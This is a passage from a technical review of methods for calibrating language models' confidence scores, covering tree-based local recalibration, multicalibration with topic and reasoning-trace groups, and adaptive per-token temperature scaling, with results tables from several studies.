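| Mixtral-8x7B, SelfCheckGPT | founders | 0.48 | 23.82 → 23.61 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | birth years | 0.36 | 11.14 → 10.95 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT | birth years | 0.01 | 10.25 → 10.21 | 0.04 |
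| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT | founders | 0.00 | 12.21 → 12.01 | 0.20 |

The tree did better than global isotonic regression in every row, usually by a small margin. The median gain was 0.95, or about 0.005 on the ordinary scale, and the largest was 0.037 on the ordinary scale. Most of the improvement over the raw scores came from the global fit, which lowered the average from 73.2 to 24.6, and the tree lowered it further to 22.7. The tree also slightly raised the calibration loss in 13 of the 17 rows, so a comparison by calibration alone would have favoured the global fit.

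Mistral-7B's birth years with SelfCheckGPT, where the curves for Indian and Chinese people were poor, rank second from the bottom. But the tree brought the nationality curves closer to the diagonal, so the badly calibrated answers were probably few. A point on a reliability diagram looks much the same whether it represents five answers or five hundred. In the Brier score, an error of 0.2 that affects 1% of answers adds only 0.0004, however serious it is for the people those answers are about.

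The choice of confidence method could matter more than local correction. For Mistral-7B on composers, SelfCheckGPT with global isotonic regression scored 20.27, well below the 26.61 for stated probabilities with the tree. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different prompts and the model may have given different answers.

### How well grouping loss predicted the gain

Across the 17 rows, the correlation between the remaining grouping loss and the gain is 0.94. It falls to 0.57 without the three rows that have the most grouping loss. The estimate was therefore good at identifying the few cases where the tree helped a lot, but much worse at ranking the others.

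The estimated grouping loss was furthest from the gain for LLaMA-13B on composers, where the estimate was 1.48 and the gain was 3.58. In the three-part split of the Brier score, irreducible loss cannot change and calibration loss rose by 0.61, so grouping loss probably fell by about 4.2 to produce that gain. The estimate is only a lower bound, and here it seems to have captured about a third of what the tree removed. Mixtral on composers was similar. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also found that gains tended to exceed the estimate in their hate-speech experiments, for the same reason.

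The estimate for the stated probabilities on founders was too high. It was close to 0.9 for both LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B, but each gained only 0.27, partly because the eight-leaf tree left 40% to 50% of the estimated loss uncorrected.

A global fit can add grouping loss by merging scores that have different accuracies, which would make it easier for the tree to improve on that fit. For LLaMA-7B with SelfCheckGPT on composers, isotonic regression raised the estimated grouping loss from 4.67 to 8.83. Merging can explain only about 0.7 of that 4.16 increase, because the Brier score minus the calibration loss, which equals grouping loss plus irreducible loss, rose only from 33.11 to 33.78. The rest was probably there from the start, and the estimator failed to detect it on the raw scores. The gain of 6.88 therefore does not come from a badly damaged baseline.

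Some agreement between the estimate and the gain is unsurprising, because both relied on trees that split the same embeddings. If the estimate is small, such a tree would probably gain little, but another local method might still find differences that the tree cannot.

### How many leaves

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of leaves for LLaMA-13B on composers. Global isotonic regression scored 30.62, while the tree scored 26.52 with two leaves, 26.01 with eight, 25.44 with 32 and 25.90 with 64. A single split achieved almost nine tenths of the gain from eight leaves, so most of the useful variation among the questions was between two broad groups.

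The baseline of 30.62 does not match the 37.36 in the main comparison for the same model and kind of question. The researchers do not explain the difference, which is larger than 15 of the 17 gains. They may have used another confidence method, but the difference is still a reason not to rely on any single row, especially as the results have no error bars.

### Open-ended questions and small samples

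The advantage disappeared on open-ended questions. Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B with SelfCheckGPT on two sets of questions with short factual answers (SciQ and TriviaQA) and two with longer answers (TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and a set of medical flashcards).

| Dataset | Questions | Grouping loss after global isotonic | Brier, global isotonic → tree |
|---|---|---|---|
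| SciQ | 1,000 | 2.74 | 50.16 → 48.65 |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 0.00 | 51.43 → 51.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.00 | 38.90 → 41.36 |
| Medical flashcards | 1,000 | 0.00 | 29.62 → 32.58 |

The researchers conclude that their method suits questions about particular entities and not long, open-ended answers. They may be right, but the open-ended datasets were also about a tenth the size of the YAGO sets. If the researchers again used half the questions for fitting, each leaf had only 50 to 60 labelled answers. The tree more than doubled the calibration loss on both open-ended sets, as one would expect from noisy fits in small leaves. The zeros are also weak evidence, because real differences between regions are harder to find in a small sample. A test with 10,000 open-ended questions would help show whether the type of question or the sample size explains these results.

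Other methods that fit a calibrator per region try to cope with small samples. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) embeds each question and answer with a small separate model, so its method also works on language models whose internals are closed. It divides the embeddings into cells with a kd-tree, which splits along one dimension after another without using the correctness labels. This avoids fitting the regions to noise in the labels, but the splits may not separate inputs whose miscalibration differs.

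Manggala and colleagues use histogram binning within each cell, with a minimum number of labelled answers per bin. If the minimum is 50, a cell with 600 labelled answers gets 12 bins, but a cell with 60 gets only one, so every answer in it receives the same confidence whatever its original score. To reduce overfitting, a second version first fits a smooth scaling function that shares information between cells. They report improvements of roughly 10% to 40% in calibration within cells. That measure favours their method because it uses the same kind of cells that the method corrects.

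*Clustered Calibration* (2025) pulls each region's calibrator towards a global one, so a region with few labels stays close to the confidence-only correction. It can build its regions by clustering inputs that fall in the same leaves of many trees. A new input receives a weighted mixture of several clusters' corrections. This avoids the jump that a single tree produces when two similar questions fall on opposite sides of a split.

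## Correcting overlapping groups: question topics and reasoning traces

A decision tree puts every question in exactly one leaf, but many natural groups overlap. A question about drug regulation belongs to both medicine and law, and separate calibrators for the two topics might give it two different confidences. Treating every combination of groups as its own region would avoid the conflict, but ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 combinations, and most would contain few or no labelled answers. Multicalibration keeps the overlapping groups and adjusts a single confidence score until it is calibrated within each of them.

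### What multicalibration requires

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. In one example, a lender gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole but far too low for the members who would reliably repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and those members can be one of the groups if the lender's data can identify them.

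For a language model's answers and a collection of groups $G$, the requirement is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f = p,\; X \in g) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every } g \in G.$$

Real scores never meet this exactly, so there has to be a tolerance. Let $w_{p,g}$ be the share of all answers that belong to group $g$ and have confidence $p$, and let $\Delta_{p,g}$ be the average residual of those answers. The score is multicalibrated to within a tolerance $\alpha$ if

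$$\sum_p w_{p,g}\,\Delta_{p,g}^2 \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

Weighting by size makes the requirement easier for small groups to meet. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group with 1% of the answers passes however wrong its confidences are, because its size-weighted error cannot exceed 0.01.

### Shifting one group at a time

The standard algorithm, which Detommaso and colleagues call iterative grouped histogram binning, extends histogram binning to overlapping groups:

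1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each combination of a group and a confidence level, compute the weighted error $w_{p,g}\,\Delta_{p,g}^2$ from the labelled answers.
3. Take the combination with the largest weighted error and add $\Delta_{p,g}$ to the confidence of every answer in it.
4. Round again, and repeat from step 2 until every group is within the tolerance.

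Suppose 5% of answers are medical ones with confidence 0.9, and 70% of those are correct. The average residual is −0.2 and the weighted error is $0.05 \times 0.2^2 = 0.002$. Shifting these answers' confidence to 0.7 lowers the Brier score on the labelled data by the same 0.002, apart from small rounding effects. A shift that helps one group can increase another's error, so the search has to repeat, but it must end because the Brier score cannot fall forever. To correct the confidence of a new answer, the system applies the recorded shifts in the same order.

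*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023) proves a more general link between the two goals. If multicalibration fails for some group at some confidence level, one can use that group to lower the squared error there. But the algorithm can only find errors that its groups reveal. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) illustrates this with an example that has three equally common inputs and a tolerance of 0.2. The original groups are {1, 3} and {2}.

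| Input | True chance of being correct | Raw confidence | After correcting {1, 3} and {2} | After adding the group {1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Brier score | | 0.497 | 0.227 | 0.013 |

Input 2 has a weighted error of $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9^2 = 0.27$, so the algorithm shifts its confidence to 0. Inputs 1 and 3 share a confidence of 0.2 and have an average accuracy of 0.5, which gives a weighted error of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.3^2 = 0.06$. The algorithm stops there, although the confidence on input 1 is too low by 0.8, because the opposite error on input 3 partly cancels it. A stricter tolerance would move both confidences to 0.5 and lower the Brier score to 0.167, but each would still be wrong by 0.5.

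If input 1 also forms a group of its own, its weighted error is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8^2 = 0.213$. This exceeds the tolerance, so the algorithm shifts the input's confidence to 1.

### Overfitting and its remedies

With real data, some of the shifts will fit noise. Suppose the algorithm shifts a set of answers that needed no correction. If the set contains $n$ of the $N$ labelled answers and its accuracy is $q$, noise in the shift raises the mean squared error within the set by $q(1-q)/n$ on average. The set makes up $n/N$ of all answers, so the overall Brier score rises by $q(1-q)/N$, whatever the size of the set. With 5,000 labels and an accuracy of 0.7, each unnecessary shift raises the score by about 0.00004, and a hundred of them raise it by about 0.004. The real increase is probably larger, because the algorithm picks the sets with the largest apparent errors, and these tend to be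 sets where noise has exaggerated the error.

Guarantees against this require many labels. The simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give on the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows with the sixth power of $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the share of the population in the smallest group. Halving the smallest group therefore multiplies the bound by 64. They also give a better bound, but small groups still require many labels. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies the repeated rounding as a further difficulty. The algorithm rounds because the definition refers to answers with the same confidence, and without rounding there might be only one answer at each value.

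Detommaso and colleagues made three changes. The first was to use larger sets, each containing all the answers in a group with confidence at most $p$, or at least $p$, instead of only those at exactly $p$. If the average residual is zero in all of these larger sets, it is also zero at each confidence level, provided that accuracy changes continuously with confidence. Larger sets also have more labels. An unnecessary shift does the same harm whatever the size of the set, so it makes sense to use shifts on sets where a real error would affect many answers.

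The second change was to replace the constant shift with a two-parameter curve, much like Platt scaling, because answers in the larger sets have different confidences. The third was to add early stopping. The algorithm checks the Brier score on a separate validation set after each round and stops when the score no longer improves or when the next set to correct is too small.

The original algorithm had an average Brier score of 0.2517 on MMLU, and the version with all three changes scored 0.2254. Larger sets alone lowered the score to 0.2269, so they account for most of the improvement. The two-parameter curves alone raised it to 0.2597, because answers at a single confidence level give almost no basis for fitting a slope.

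### How much of the gain was global

In an early application of multicalibration to language models' answers, Detommaso and colleagues (2024) used six question-answering datasets and four older models: StableBeluga-13B, Flan-T5-base, Bloomz-7b1 and Mistral-7B. They measured confidence with P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct.

None of the datasets came with groups suitable for every model, so the researchers built them in two ways. First, they converted the questions into embeddings and clustered them together with the confidence scores. Second, they had a language model draw up a list of categories, such as algebra or common misconceptions, and assign each question to the categories that fit. These categories are easier for people to interpret than the clusters but require extra calls to a model for every new question.

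The table shows Brier scores averaged over the four models, with groups formed by clustering. The confidence-only column gives the better of two scores, one from histogram binning and one from the two-parameter curve fitted to all answers at once.

| Dataset | Raw | Best confidence-only | Original multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.3242 | 0.2444 | 0.2588 | 0.2416 |
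| MMLU | 0.3045 | 0.2281 | 0.2517 | 0.2254 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.2608 | 0.2357 | 0.2517 | 0.2360 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.4762 | 0.2036 | 0.3051 | 0.2016 |
| MathQA | 0.3767 | 0.1727 | 0.1898 | 0.1727 |
| TriviaQA | 0.2802 | 0.2008 | 0.2078 | 0.1974 |

The original algorithm did worse than confidence-only recalibration on every dataset. The improved one did better on four datasets, but by at most 0.0034. On MMLU, a confidence-only method achieved 0.0764 of the total 0.0791 drop in the score, or 97%. The confidence-only share was at least 95% on every other dataset.

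On MathQA the groups added nothing, and the confidence score may have been nearly useless. When the researchers treated every confidence above 0.5 as a prediction that the answer was correct, both confidence-only methods and the improved multicalibration method were right 77.79% of the time. That would happen if all the corrected confidences were below 0.5 and 22.21% of the answers were correct. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.2221 would then produce a Brier score of 0.1728, almost the same as the methods' scores.

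A simpler method did about as well as the improved iterative algorithm. It fits one logistic regression to the confidence and group memberships, which gives each group one adjustment that applies at every confidence level. It scored 0.2239 on MMLU, slightly better than the iterative algorithm, and 0.1976 on TriviaQA, slightly worse. The small gain from these clusters thus seems to have come mainly from correcting differences in their average overconfidence, which does not require a search over confidence levels.

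Replacing P(True) with the probabilities of the answer options lowered the two-parameter curve's score on MMLU by 0.0205, to 0.2076, without using groups. This improvement is over seven times the gain from groups, although the comparison is imperfect because the confidence source also determined which answer counted as the model's choice.

The pattern was similar when Detommaso and colleagues measured calibration within 16 broad MMLU topics, using categories that a language model had assigned. Averaged over topics, the squared calibration error was 0.091 for the raw scores, 0.027 after fitting one curve to all answers, and 0.023 after the improved multicalibration. Using the groups helped in all 16 topics, but most of the error within topics came from overconfidence that the topics shared.

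### Tests on other classifiers and on separate cells

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, found much the same for ordinary classifiers. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five datasets of tables, two of text and two of images, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. Here the confidence was the probability of a label, such as whether an online comment was toxic, and the measure was smECE in the worst group. Three results show the range:

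| Classifier and data | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, medical spending survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement in the first case and beat multicalibration in the second, even though it did not use the groups. Multicalibration was clearly better only on the product reviews. Classifiers that were already well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated within groups too. On tabular data, multicalibration did not significantly improve simple neural networks. On text and images, it improved the worst group in five of six cases, and isotonic regression did so in four.

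Hansen and colleagues also found multicalibration sensitive to its settings. Many settings gave no improvement, and searching for good ones could take hours. They therefore recommend trying a confidence-only method first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable. However, their groups were based on features that people might want to protect, such as religion or age, or on words like "book" in a product review. Groups chosen because they predict the classifier's errors might have helped more.

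The cells that Manggala and colleagues use do not overlap, so each can have its own calibrator. Their more robust version first models the chance that an answer with confidence $h$ in cell $s$ is correct as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(B_0 + U_s + (B_1 + V_s)\,h\right)}}.$$

All cells share $B_0$ and $B_1$, while $U_s$ and $V_s$ give each cell its own intercept and slope. $U_s$ and $V_s$ stay close to zero in cells with few labelled answers. The method then computes histogram bins for each cell, using the fitted values in place of the correctness labels.

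A guarantee again requires many labels. The researchers recommend about 300 labelled answers per bin if there are 1,000 in total, and about 500 if there are 20,000, to keep every bin within 0.1 of its true accuracy whatever the distribution of the data. A thousand labels would therefore be enough for only three bins across all the cells. In their experiments, they accepted weaker guarantees and used three to ten bins per cell.

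They tested Mistral and Gemma models on MMLU, with two ways of asking the models to state their confidence. The average calibration error within cells was 0.53 to 0.64 for the raw scores, 0.20 to 0.26 after Platt scaling, and 0.15 to 0.18 after the cell-based method. The cell-based method had a lower error than Platt scaling in all four comparisons, by 0.019 to 0.109.

Manggala and colleagues also report better decisions about which answers to withhold, but this result is harder to interpret. On Mistral with one of the prompts, Platt scaling lowered their measure of these decisions from 0.269 to 0.122, although Platt scaling normally doesn't change how answers are ranked. The measure averages accuracy over fixed thresholds from 0 to 1, so it seems to depend on how high the confidences are as well as how well they rank the answers.

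### Groups from the written reasoning

A model's reasoning may be a better indicator of whether its answer is correct than the question's topic. Fedorova and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They used the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro and the short-answer benchmarks TriviaQA and PopQA. The model's accuracy ranged from 83% on MMLU to 21% on PopQA. As in the earlier experiments, the confidence was P(True), here computed from a prompt that contained the question and the answer but not the reasoning.

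A larger model, Gemma4-31B, read each reasoning trace and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. The questions included whether the trace expressed uncertainty about the answer, treated at least two answers as plausible, revised an earlier claim, or checked a key step independently. Gemma was not given the original question, the correct answer or the confidence. Each property defined a group, and the groups could overlap. Clustering the question embeddings produced 27 to 42 topic groups per benchmark.

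The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions, and the global correction is histogram binning.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Global | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

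The global correction still achieved 65% to 86% of the improvement, but groups mattered far more than in the 2024 experiments. On MMLU they lowered the Brier score by another 0.025, about nine times as much as Detommaso and colleagues' clusters did, though the models differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Topics alone accounted for 0.010 of the 0.025. Adding topics to the reasoning groups made almost no difference on any benchmark except PopQA.

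The topic correction missed large differences in accuracy among answers to MMLU's computer-security questions. After the correction, 87 held-out answers in this group had a confidence between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence, 76.1%, was close to their accuracy, 74.7%. But in the reasoning traces for 34 of them, the model had treated several answers as plausible, and only 50.0% of these 34 were correct, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. Average confidence was about 76% in both sets. Replacing it with each set's accuracy would lower the Brier score of the 87 answers by about 0.04, as much as in the earlier example of history and arithmetic. However, the researchers picked this case as an illustration, and the 87 answers are only 2% of the MMLU test set.

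The size of the gain also depended on how the traces were read. Fedorova and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models as readers, and with four features that a simple program can compute. These were the trace's length and the frequency of three kinds of wording: hedging phrases such as "perhaps", contrasting words such as "however", and tentative phrases such as "I think".

| Added to the topic groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
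|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3-4B's reading | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B's reading | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.170 | 0.108 |
| Length and phrase counts | 0.118 | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.113 |
| Gemma4-31B's reading | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On MMLU, the gain over topics was less than half as large when Qwen3-8B read its own traces as when Gemma read them. Counting phrases took almost no compute and worked about as well as Qwen3-8B's reading on three of the four benchmarks. Using Gemma's reading would mean running a second model, with almost four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, on every answer.

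These results combine the effect of local correction with the effect of new information. A second prompt that included the reasoning might have produced a better confidence score, leaving less for the groups to correct, but the experiments have no such baseline. The researchers prefer groups because grouping works with any initial score and multicalibration can keep the topics calibrated at the same time. They also point out that the traces need not describe the model's actual computation accurately, as long as their visible properties correlate with errors in the confidence score.

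Correcting confidence using only the reasoning traces also improved calibration within topics, even though the algorithm had no information about topics. In the MMLU topics examined most closely, answers with an initial confidence above 90% were still miscalibrated after the global correction. They were overconfident if the trace contained expressions of uncertainty and underconfident if it did not. Correcting for these expressions therefore helps in several topics at once.

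The researchers suggest from this that the errors depend on how the model reasoned rather than on what it was asked. That claim is too strong for PopQA, where correcting by topic alone gave a better Brier score than correcting by reasoning alone. The squared calibration error in PopQA's worst topic was 0.436 after the global correction, 0.192 after the reasoning correction and 0.090 after the topic correction.

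### When new groups can help

Fedorova and colleagues also state what new groups must add to be useful. Suppose the algorithm has already run with the old groups. The new groups can lower the Brier score only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- at some step, shifting a new group would have removed more weighted error than the shift the algorithm made;
- after the last step, at least one new group is still outside the tolerance.

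If neither condition holds, adding the new groups changes nothing, because the algorithm makes the same shifts in the same order and stops at the same point. In the three-input example, the group {1} meets the second condition. The reasoning groups met the first on all four benchmarks.

Meeting a condition does not guarantee an improvement. In another of the researchers' examples, three equally common inputs have true chances of 1, 0 and 0.6 and confidences of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The only group is {1, 2}, and the algorithm corrects inputs 1 and 2 separately because their confidences differ. The corrected confidences are 1, 0 and 0.2, with a Brier score of 0.133.

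If we add a group that contains all three inputs, the largest weighted error belongs to inputs 1 and 3 together, and the algorithm shifts both from 0.2 to their average accuracy, 0.8. Input 2 was already at 0.8, so all three now have the same confidence and the Brier score is 0.32. The algorithm then stops. A stricter tolerance would not help, because inputs 1 and 2 belong to the same groups and now have the same confidence, so no later shift can separate them. The original score distinguished them, although in the wrong order, and the extra group led the algorithm to erase that distinction.

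The value of a group depends on the task, as an experiment on safety shows. Fedorova and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to judge whether responses in the BeaverTails dataset were unsafe and used the same ten questions about its reasoning. Topics alone gave a Brier score of 0.107, and adding the ten reasoning groups lowered it only to 0.106. Adding five more questions written for this task, including whether the trace described a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102. But the squared calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106, so the better overall score may have come at the expense of some topics.

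### Transfer to other benchmarks

The labelled answers used to fit a correction may not resemble the questions that a system later receives. Fedorova and colleagues therefore fitted each correction on one benchmark and tested it on another, in all twelve possible directions. These four show the range of Brier scores:

| Fitted on → tested on | None | Global | Topics | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
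| MMLU-Pro → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |

The global correction was worse than no correction in five of the twelve directions, all of them to or from PopQA. Qwen3-8B is usually wrong on PopQA and usually right on MMLU, so a correction fitted on one is badly wrong on the other. Topic groups did little to prevent this, probably because clusters of questions from one benchmark describe another poorly. Expressed uncertainty, by contrast, means roughly the same thing on PopQA and MMLU. The reasoning correction did better than the global and topic corrections in every direction, and better than the combined topic and reasoning correction in eleven of the twelve.

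Some of this advantage would disappear if the user had enough labels from the new benchmark to refit the global correction. On PopQA, a refitted global correction scored 0.148, slightly better than the 0.159 of the best reasoning correction from another benchmark, which was fitted on TriviaQA. But in all six directions that do not involve PopQA, and from PopQA to TriviaQA, the reasoning correction fitted on the other benchmark did better than a global correction fitted on the test benchmark.

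## A separate temperature for every token

The corrections based on reasoning traces transferred well between benchmarks, but fitting them required labelled answers from one benchmark, which adaptive temperature scaling does not need. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to choose a temperature for each token from the model's hidden state. They trained it on general instructions and tested it on benchmarks not used in training. The Llama-2 and Qwen chat models they used are several generations old, but researchers still use the method as a baseline.

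### How the network sets the temperature

Xie and colleagues add a small network, called a head, to the finished language model to set a temperature for each token, rather than fitting one temperature for all inputs. At each token position, the head takes the last layer's hidden state and outputs a number $\tau$. The method then multiplies every logit at that position by $e^{\tau}$, which is equivalent to using a temperature of $e^{-\tau}$.

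Since all the logits at a position get the same positive multiplier, the candidate tokens stay in the same order, but the ranking of questions by confidence can change. For example, a model might answer two questions with confidences of 0.81 and 0.70. If the head sets a temperature of 2 for the first and 1 for the second, the first might fall to 0.56 while the second stays at 0.70. A single temperature that lowered the first would also lower the second.

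The head is a single transformer layer, so it can also use the hidden states of earlier tokens. For Llama-2-7b, the head took six hours to train on one GPU and lengthened a forward pass from 1.04 to 1.12 seconds.

On multiple-choice questions, only the option letter's token counts, so each question effectively gets one temperature. For free-form answers, the confidence is the average probability of the answer's tokens, so words like "the" count as much as the name or date that makes the answer right or wrong.

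### A loss that flattens wrong predictions

The training data were the Alpaca GPT-4 instructions, a general collection of requests with written answers. At each position in a written answer, the model's top token counts as correct if it matches the next token of that answer. Let $y$ be that next token, $p$ the probabilities after scaling and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The loss is

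$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\log p_y & \text{if the top token is } y,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{V}\displaystyle\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p_v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first line is weighted cross-entropy, the negative log of the correct token's probability multiplied by a weight. It rewards high confidence. The second line is lowest when all tokens are equally likely, regardless of which one was correct. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two, and the main experiments used 0.5.

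In a vocabulary of four tokens with the same probabilities as the four options in the earlier example (0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01), a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability to 0.5625. The loss then rises from 0.105 to 0.288 if the top token is correct and falls from 1.204 to 0.837 if it is wrong. The higher temperature therefore lowers the average loss if the top token is correct less than about two thirds of the time.

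Xie and colleagues point out that cross-entropy can fall when the model becomes more confident in a wrong token. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.45 and is wrong, the correct one has 0.40, and 15 others have 0.01 each. A temperature of 0.5 raises the correct token to 0.44, which lowers the cross-entropy, but it also raises the wrong one to 0.56. The new loss never falls when a lower temperature raises the probability of a wrong top token.

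The loss, however, is biased towards low confidence. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 1,002 tokens might give the top token a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.1, with the other 1,000 sharing the remaining 0.1 equally. If the top token is correct 80% of the time, its probability needs no correction. But with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the temperature that minimises the loss is about 1.08, which lowers the top probability to 0.72. This happens because, when the top token is wrong, raising the probabilities of the 1,000 unlikely tokens reduces the loss, and a temperature can raise them only by flattening the whole distribution. This bias may help with an overconfident model, whether or not the temperature varies by token.

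### Results on three benchmarks

Xie and colleagues compared their method with temperature scaling, vector scaling and scaling binning, all fitted on the same instructions. Temperature scaling uses a single temperature, vector scaling gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and shift, and scaling binning fits a smooth correction and then sorts its outputs into bins. TruthfulQA and TriviaQA required free-form answers.

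| Model and benchmark | ECE, raw | One temperature | Vector scaling | Scaling binning | Adaptive | Brier, one temperature → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.324 | 0.296 | 0.125 | 0.295 → 0.227 |
| Llama-2-7b, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.222 | 0.069 | 0.224 → 0.217 |
| Llama-2-7b, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.197 | 0.463 → 0.264 |
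| Qwen-7b, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.215 → 0.190 |
| Qwen-7b, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.252 | 0.320 | 0.254 | 0.308 → 0.303 |
| Qwen-7b, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.369 | 0.385 | 0.165 | 0.262 → 0.188 |
| Llama-2-13b, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.246 | 0.227 | 0.092 | 0.235 → 0.211 |
| Llama-2-13b, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.061 | 0.185 → 0.200 |
| Llama-2-13b, TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.378 | 0.494 | 0.192 | 0.418 → 0.267 |

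The adaptive method had the lowest ECE in eight of the nine rows, and its gains on MMLU and TruthfulQA were large. On TriviaQA, it improved the Brier score by less than 0.01 for the two smaller models but worsened it for Llama-2-13b.

The baselines were weak because their fitting data did not resemble the benchmarks. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often transfers poorly to another. They instead fine-tune the model itself with an objective that favours flatter probabilities. Because this objective alone could make a model underconfident, they combine it with ordinary training on correct answers.

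The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how well a confidence-only method could have done with labels from the benchmark itself. Calibration loss is at least the square of ECE, so a perfect confidence-only correction would lower the Brier score by at least that much. For Llama-2-7b on MMLU, the raw Brier score was 0.313, and subtracting $0.298^2$ leaves 0.224, slightly better than the adaptive method's 0.227. By the same calculation, the confidence-only correction does better in every row except Qwen-7b on MMLU, though by only about 0.001 for Llama-2-13b on MMLU.

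The adaptive scores would also improve if recalibrated with those labels, so hidden states may still help. But a confidence-only correction could have achieved nearly all of the improvement over the raw scores. The method's clear benefit is that it can reduce overconfidence on a new task without labels from that task.

### How much of the gain came from the loss

The single temperature differed from the adaptive method in two ways: it did not use the input, and Xie and colleagues fitted it with ordinary cross-entropy. They also trained the adaptive head with other losses, including label smoothing, which pulls every prediction partly towards uniform, whether it is correct or not. This helps separate the effect of using the input from the effect of the loss. These results are for Llama-2-7b on MMLU.

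| Temperature | Loss | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 0.298 | 0.313 |
| One for all tokens | cross-entropy | 0.270 | 0.295 |
| One per token | cross-entropy | 0.226 | 0.269 |
| One per token | label smoothing | 0.149 | 0.236 |
| One per token | new loss | 0.125 | 0.227 |
| One for all tokens | new loss | not tested | not tested |

With cross-entropy as the loss, switching from one temperature to one per token lowered ECE by 0.044. Changing the loss then lowered ECE by another 0.101, which was 70% of the total improvement over a single temperature. The change of loss accounted for 62% of the improvement in Brier score.

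The last row is the missing control, a single temperature fitted with the new loss. It might have achieved much of the same gain, because Llama-2-7b was overconfident on MMLU and the loss favours lower confidence. Some single temperature would have made the model's average confidence equal its accuracy of 47.4%, since raising the temperature gradually lowers average confidence to 25%. It is unknown whether fitting with the new loss on general instructions would have found a temperature close to that one.

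The weight $\alpha$ also had a large effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113. Xie and colleagues kept it at 0.5 because 0.6 did worse on TriviaQA. The training data did not come from the benchmarks, but benchmark results influenced $\alpha$, which strongly affects overall confidence and has no counterpart in the single-temperature method.

The design of the head mattered less. A linear head on the current hidden state reached an ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.125 for the transformer layer.

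### A later comparison with both losses

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the missing control. They fitted a single temperature, vector scaling and the adaptive head with cross-entropy and with the new loss. For each method, they kept the settings, including the loss, that gave the best Brier score on a validation set.

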